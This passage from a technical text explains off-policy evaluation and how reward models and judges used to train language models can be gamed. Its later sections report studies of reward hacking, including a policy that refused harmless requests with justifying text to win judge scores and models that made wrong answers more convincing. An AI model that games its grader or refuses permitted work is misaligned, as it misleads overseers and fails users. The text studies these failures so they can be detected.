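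At a second hospital, with 571 patients, they controlled the weights more carefully. They mixed every new policy with the estimated clinical policy until all ratios were between 1/20 and 20. They also required each validation set to have an effective sample size of at least 10, with no patient accounting for more than 10% of the weight. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This result depends much less on extreme weights, but it applies to a mixed policy that chooses only the vasopressor dose, so it doesn't directly contradict the larger gain.

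### Refugee matching without an outcome model

The refugee simulation by Bastani and colleagues did not show whether the published gains were real. In their 2026 reply, Bansak and colleagues estimated those gains from recorded outcomes, using importance weighting and several doubly robust estimators. They repeated the analysis with other prediction models and assignment procedures.

The estimated gains were similar in size in every version, statistically significant in most, and consistent with the results from 2018. This is much better evidence than the original model-based estimates. A pure importance-weighted estimate doesn't use an outcome model, which could overestimate the value of the chosen assignments, so when it is computed on a separate test set, the winner's curse can't explain its gain.

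The versions reuse much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent estimates would be. If, by chance, unusually many of the refugees whose recorded location matched the policy's choice were employed, many of the estimates would rise together. Errors in the estimated assignment probabilities could have the same effect.

The number of test cases therefore matters. In the earlier calculation for 1,000 refugees, the standard error was 35%. Reducing it to 20% would take about 3,000 refugees, and a gain of 40% would then be two standard errors above zero.

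### Holding data back for a safety test

An estimate can be unbiased and still be too uncertain to justify replacing the old policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds this uncertainty into the decision. The user sets a minimum acceptable performance and a tolerated probability of error, $\delta$. The algorithm uses one part of the log to find a promising policy and the held-out part to calculate a lower confidence limit on its value from importance-weighted returns. It returns the new policy only if that limit reaches the minimum, and otherwise returns no policy.

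In the example with two treatments, the weighted outcomes have a standard error of about 0.083, so the 95% lower limit on the new policy's survival rate is $0.60-0.14=0.46$. This is below the old policy's rate of 0.70, so the new policy fails. With the same standard error, a new policy would need an estimated rate of 0.84 to pass. Four times as many patients would lower the required estimate to 0.77.

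This simple limit assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which isn't true when one patient holds most of the weight. Other limits avoid this assumption but are usually much wider.

Held-back data becomes less reliable with reuse, just as a held-out scorer does. If 20 policies all perform exactly at the required minimum and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Testing them all on the same data would correlate their results, which changes the figure but doesn't remove the problem.

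### Policies that are easier to test

If a policy will have to pass a statistical test, it makes sense to consider the test while building it. Bastani and colleagues' inference-aware method estimates the gain over the logged policy as

$$\hat\tau(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_i Y_i(W_i-1),$$

where $Y_i$ is the recorded outcome and $W_i$ the importance weight. The z-score is this gain divided by its standard error. The method uses a model fitted to training data to find the policies with the best combinations of expected gain and expected z-score. The decision-maker chooses one of them, and held-out outcomes then determine whether its gain is significant.

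If the new policy keeps the logged treatment probabilities for a case, $W_i=1$ and that case adds neither gain nor noise. Suppose a trial gives each patient one of two treatments with equal probability, in two groups of 200 patients. In the first group, always giving the better treatment would raise the average outcome by 0.20, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. In the second group, it would raise the average by 0.05, and the standard deviation is 3.

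Choosing the better treatment for everyone has an expected z-score of 1.1, too low for significance. Changing the treatment only in the first group gives up a fifth of the total gain but raises the expected z-score to 2.8. Bastani and colleagues show more generally that the policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the logged policy. It departs further from the logged policy in cases where the treatments differ more and the outcomes vary less.

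This approach doesn't bring back overlap. The model's errors may produce a poor policy or an overoptimistic forecast of the z-score, but the final estimate uses outcomes that the optimizer didn't use. The decision-maker must also choose the policy before looking at those outcomes.

### An evaluator trained alongside the policy

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, go further and make accurate evaluation part of the training objective:

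$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big(V^\pi(s)-\hat V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the policy's true value from state $s$, $\hat V(s)$ is the evaluator's prediction, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for a mismatch. If the evaluator is fixed, a larger penalty can't increase the policy's return. To see why, write $J_1$ and $g_1$ for the return and squared error of the best policy at a penalty of $\beta_1$, and $J_2$ and $g_2$ for those at a larger penalty $\beta_2$. Since each policy is the best at its own penalty,

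$$J_1-\beta_1g_1\ge J_2-\beta_1g_2,\qquad J_2-\beta_2g_2\ge J_1-\beta_2g_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta_2-\beta_1)(g_1-g_2)\ge0$, so the error can't rise with the penalty. The first inequality then gives $J_1-J_2\ge\beta_1(g_1-g_2)\ge0$, so the return can't rise either. In experiments on three simple video games, a fixed evaluator did produce this trade-off, as the policy became predictable but its return fell.

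To avoid this loss, Deshmukh and colleagues train the evaluator together with the policy. At every update, the current policy runs briefly from a few chosen starting states. The evaluator receives those states and their returns, and predicts the policy's value in other states. It learns by comparing its predictions with the returns of recent policies in full episodes. The table shows average absolute errors on three simulated robot tasks, measured against extensive rollouts. The ordinary policies were trained without the penalty.

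| Policy and evaluation method | Running robot | Reaching arm | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, FQE | 29.2 | 62.2 | 46.6 |
| Ordinary policy, step-by-step importance weighting | 5.3 | 37.3 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary policy, doubly robust estimate | 7.3 | 35.3 | 15.8 |
| Evaluation-aware policy, its own evaluator | 4.2 | 13.9 | 16.5 |

The evaluation-aware policies earned between 99.9% and 105.2% of the ordinary policies' returns. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) had the largest error on all three tasks, so using recorded outcomes gave more accurate estimates than a purely fitted critic, even over episodes of 1,000 steps. Deshmukh and colleagues left out importance weighting of whole episodes because its variance would have been too large.

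Training the evaluator and the policy together creates evaluator overlap by the definition used here, because the evaluator's predictions influence the policy it later scores. Deshmukh and colleagues see joint training as the solution to the trade-off, since the evaluator can adapt to the policy and the policy doesn't have to become predictable on its own. They offer the comparison with rollouts as evidence that the scores can be trusted.

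The overlap is also less dangerous. A critic-greedy policy benefits whenever its critic overrates an action. This objective rewards the policy's actual return and penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so the policy gains nothing from an inflated score. The evaluator also uses fresh returns from the policy it is scoring, whereas an offline critic has only logged data.

However, the average absolute error doesn't show whether the remaining errors tend to be overestimates, and a policy could look predictable in training but behave differently elsewhere. In one test, the short runs omitted the obstacles the policy would face in use and used steps twice as long. The evaluator's average error was 1.65, still lower than the 1.97 for the best standard method on the same policy. But the approach needs new full episodes throughout training, so a hospital that has only its past records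 can't use it.

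## Reward models and judges that both train and grade language models

Training a language model fits the same framework. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model is the policy, because it gives every possible response a probability. A reward model or a judge takes the critic's place. A reward model is a network that learns to score responses, usually from people's choices between pairs of them. A judge scores responses using written instructions, often a rubric that lists weighted criteria for each prompt. Most methods treat the whole response as one decision, so the score estimates an immediate reward.

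Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. When a judge provides the scores, responses it overrates become more likely along with the good ones.

### New prompts and new judges

A developer can hold out prompts, a judge, or both, and the two tests answer different questions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ into three parts:

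$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as overrating long answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Scoring more prompts averages out the noise but not the bias. If a model has learned to write long answers, it will also write them for new prompts, and the same judge will overrate those too. New prompts can therefore test whether a gain carries over to new questions, but testing whether it exists outside one judge's biases requires a different judge.

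Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, tested a model on held-out prompts but scored it with the same judge used in training. They turned about 100,000 technical documents into questions with rubrics, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer them without seeing the documents. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, saw the relevant passage and the rubric. On the held-out questions, the average score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. GPT-OSS-20B gave those scores, as well as the training rewards and the validation scores used to pick the final checkpoint. Scoring a policy on new patients with its construction critic creates the same overlap.

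Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out score can't rule out reward hacking specific to this judge, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement it should represent. They had no human ratings or second judge to compare it with.

They also tested the model on four benchmarks with answer keys, which need no judge. Accuracy rose by 0.9 and 2.8 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, and by 8.7 and 8.1 points on two sets of graduate-level science questions. This suggests part of the improvement is real. But the average gain was 5.1 points, compared with 45.6 on the judge's scale. The benchmarks measure different skills from those the judge scored, so they can't show how much of the 45.6-point gain is real. The results also come from a single training run.

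### One gain, two judges

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex instructions, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. Every five steps they scored the model on 81 validation prompts, and they reported the best of ten checkpoints. Its average score was 0.795, up from 0.756 before training, a gain of 0.039. They then generated new responses from the original and trained models and graded them with a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The gain shrank to 0.023, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero ($p=0.243$).

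The gain was 0.016 smaller under GPT-5.4-mini, but Gemini's biases may not be the cause, because the responses changed along with the judge. Even under Gemini, a fresh sample would have given a somewhat different gain, and probably a smaller one because of the winner's curse in choosing among ten checkpoints. The judges may also use the scale differently, so that GPT-5.4-mini gives fewer points for the same improvement. The reported effect sizes imply standard errors of about 0.017 and 0.020 for the two gains. If the estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.026, which is larger than the difference itself.

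Rao and Callison-Burch say that their check can't isolate the effect of the judge. A cleaner design would have both judges grade both sets of responses. Comparing Gemini's scores for the old and new responses would show the effect of resampling, and comparing the two judges' scores for the same responses would show the effect of the judge. Holdout Best-of-N could correct for noise in Gemini's scores, but not for Gemini's biases.

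### Proxy and gold reward models

The usual design for studying this problem comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). A gold reward model stands in for human preferences and labels the data used to train a proxy reward model. The policy then trains against the proxy, and the gold model scores the result. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarizes the paper's finding that, beyond a certain point, further optimization against the proxy lowers the gold score.

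Later studies often use a stronger judge as the gold standard, although it too has biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that these biases needn't matter for detecting reward hacking. A fixed bias moves a judge's whole curve up or down, but can't make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises. The argument holds if the bias is the same for every response. If both judges overrate long answers and the model's answers get longer, both curves can rise while quality falls. As with agreement between critics, the absence of a gap is therefore only weak evidence that the model isn't reward hacking.

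*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured the gap with a panel of three judges from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel scored the responses but never supplied a training reward. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92% in both domains. All the judges used the same rubrics.

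At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The levels are hard to interpret because a judge that makes occasional mistakes will wrongly credit some criteria even if the policy doesn't change. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is more informative. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint.

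Using a better judge in training solved only part of the problem. The panel of three judges compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were rated 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A held-out judge that uses the training rubric has the same gaps as the rubric, even if it is independent in every other way.

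Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without using another judge. They have the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them from the prompt alone. This difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. Across the four main runs, its correlation with the panel's scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and it always reached its best value within 100 steps of their peak. The measure takes little compute, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it only tracks how well the model has absorbed those criteria.

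### When the gold judge is misled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the proxy-and-gold design to compare judges that score responses directly with judges that write out their reasoning first. Both kinds were smaller Qwen3 models trained to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of the gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Liu and colleagues then trained three language models against these judges and had the gold judge grade the results on 1,000 held-out prompts.

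Most policies trained with judges that scored directly eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising, slowly until about 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

Accuracy on a fixed test set didn't predict which judges would train good policies. The largest direct judge, with 14 billion parameters, scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored only 85.9, but its policies did far better by the gold scores. This judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters but without that extra training scored 86.0, and its policies failed in the same way as the direct judges' policies.

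Despite its high gold scores, the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge gave poor answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of its responses and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, then added text that made the refusal look justified. Changing the gold judge's instructions to target this trick didn't stop it.

The responses also misled a judge that was not used in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's much stronger o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a policy trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The other two base models did not score as high.

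In this experiment the gold judge had shaped the training judge, so agreement between them was weak evidence. GPT-4.1 was held out in the ordinary sense, with a different task and different prompts, and it still gave high scores to useless answers. But OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so the result doesn't show whether judges from other developers would also score these answers highly.

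### More convincing wrong answers

Using known answers instead of a gold judge avoids this uncertainty. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school maths problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected. The answer format deliberately left little room for reasoning, to keep accuracy low. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

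If $c$ is the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between the judge's pass rate $p$ and the accuracy is

$$p-c=(1-c)f-cm\;\le\;1-c.$$

Before training, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and rejected 4% of correct ones, which gives a gap of 0.51. After training, the gap averaged 0.74 over three runs, close to the limit of about 0.80. The gap has less room to grow when the model is usually right. In a test that allowed full reasoning, accuracy was 84% before training, and the gap after training was only 0.09.

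Zhou also ran the same training with the correct answers as the reward. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap barely changed, so the judge's reward caused the inflation, not the training algorithm. The effect appeared in three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge.

Other judges then scored answers from before and after training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

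| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

A held-out judge would have exposed only some of the inflation. The Llama judge's acceptance rate rose by about a third as much as the training judge's, and the larger Qwen judge's by about three quarters as much. Using the three families together as the training reward made the problem worse. On a smaller test set, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

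A judge told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's reduced this to 1.2%. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the one it is grading, and it accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The rate at which it accepts wrong answers therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems, which was about 7% for Qwen3-4B when it could reason. As the training reward, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

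The remedy requires a judge that can solve the task and an answer that it can match. On programming problems, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced inflation for a judge with 8 billion parameters but increased it for one with 1.7 billion, whose solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks such as essays to future work.

### How independent is a second judge?

A judge can influence a policy without scoring it during training. Many developers train models on responses written by a stronger model, and may later use that model as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the resulting bias, which can occur when the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same model, when one descends from the other, or when they belong to the same family. The judge overrates a student model that has picked up its style, format or wording,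 whereas in ordinary self-preference it overrates its own responses.

To measure the bias, Li and colleagues trained one student on responses from model A and another on responses from model B, then had A and B each compare the two students. Let $W_{AA}$ be the win rate that judge A gives A's student, and $\bar W_A$ the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The preference leakage score is

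$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{AA}-\bar W_A}{\bar W_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-\bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right).$$

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60%, each student's average win rate is 50% and the score is 20%. The table shows averages over two benchmarks.

| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
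| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large whenever Gemini was one of the two models and close to zero otherwise. The score measures how far the judges disagree in favour of their own students, so it can't show whether one judge or both caused the disagreement. GPT-4o and Llama may have little bias, or they may share the same one. These models are from 2024, and the size of the effect may differ for current ones. Li and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the share of training data that came from the judge.

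Judges can share errors without sharing any training data with the policy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with a known better one. Their average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. For $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

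$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

which comes to 1.4 for these three. Across the six frontier judges in the study, errors were about as similar between developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open model was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. A majority vote of the three frontier judges was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven.

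Some of that correlation may come from the benchmark. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the judges appear to share an error. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and judges otherwise make independent errors on 5% of pairs. Their measured accuracy would be about 92%, and their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.33. The study found that random label errors made little difference for its ten small judges, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels would have little effect on the measured correlation.

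*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. It finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. It lists shared training, overly literal readings of the rubric and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but can't determine which were responsible.

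*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) re-scored its trained model's answers with two judges from other families, without the training rubric, and the gains remained. The paper says that a reward-hacking policy could not have produced such a rise by replaying the training signal. The check does make it less likely that the gains came from errors specific to the training judge or its rubric. But judges from other families also accepted Zhou's wrong answers, so a successful check does not rule out errors that judges share across families.

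### Safeguards in use

The most common safeguard is to reserve a stronger judge for evaluation. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and used GPT-OSS-120B only to grade the finished policies. In their comparison of true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, the policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B had the higher average in 15 of 16 matched cases. This may be because GPT-OSS-20B is a better judge than the much smaller Qwen model, but shared biases could also account for some of the advantage, since it belongs to the same family as the final grader. A grader from a third family would help separate the two explanations.

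Human ratings can show whether the evaluation judge is reliable. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained chatbots to satisfy simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices. Llama-3.1-8B supplied the rewards, and GPT-4.1-mini separately rated how harmful the responses were. The three authors also rated 150 responses themselves, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, compared with 0.82 between one author and the other two.

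This check rightly uses responses from the training runs under study, because a judge that does well on ordinary responses might fail on those that training has produced. The judge tended to rate the advice responses as less harmful than the authors did, so Eshuijs and colleagues use its scores to track changes rather than absolute levels of harm. The check covered 50 responses per task and only the authors rated them, so it could easily miss a rare type of response that the judge scores wrongly.

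The measure of agreement should also match how the judge will be used. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognizing which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help the judge choose between answers to the same prompt. When it picked the best of four responses, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. It had given identical scores to about two thirds of the pairs of responses. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

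Running the output is the strongest check where a task allows it. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then used the same model as a judge to pick the best one for each problem. The judge did not see the unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. With one candidate per problem, the judge approved about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed the tests. With 16 candidates, the judge approved 88% of the programs it had picked, but only 29% passed the tests. The policy's weights never changed, so selection alone produced nearly all of the apparent improvement.
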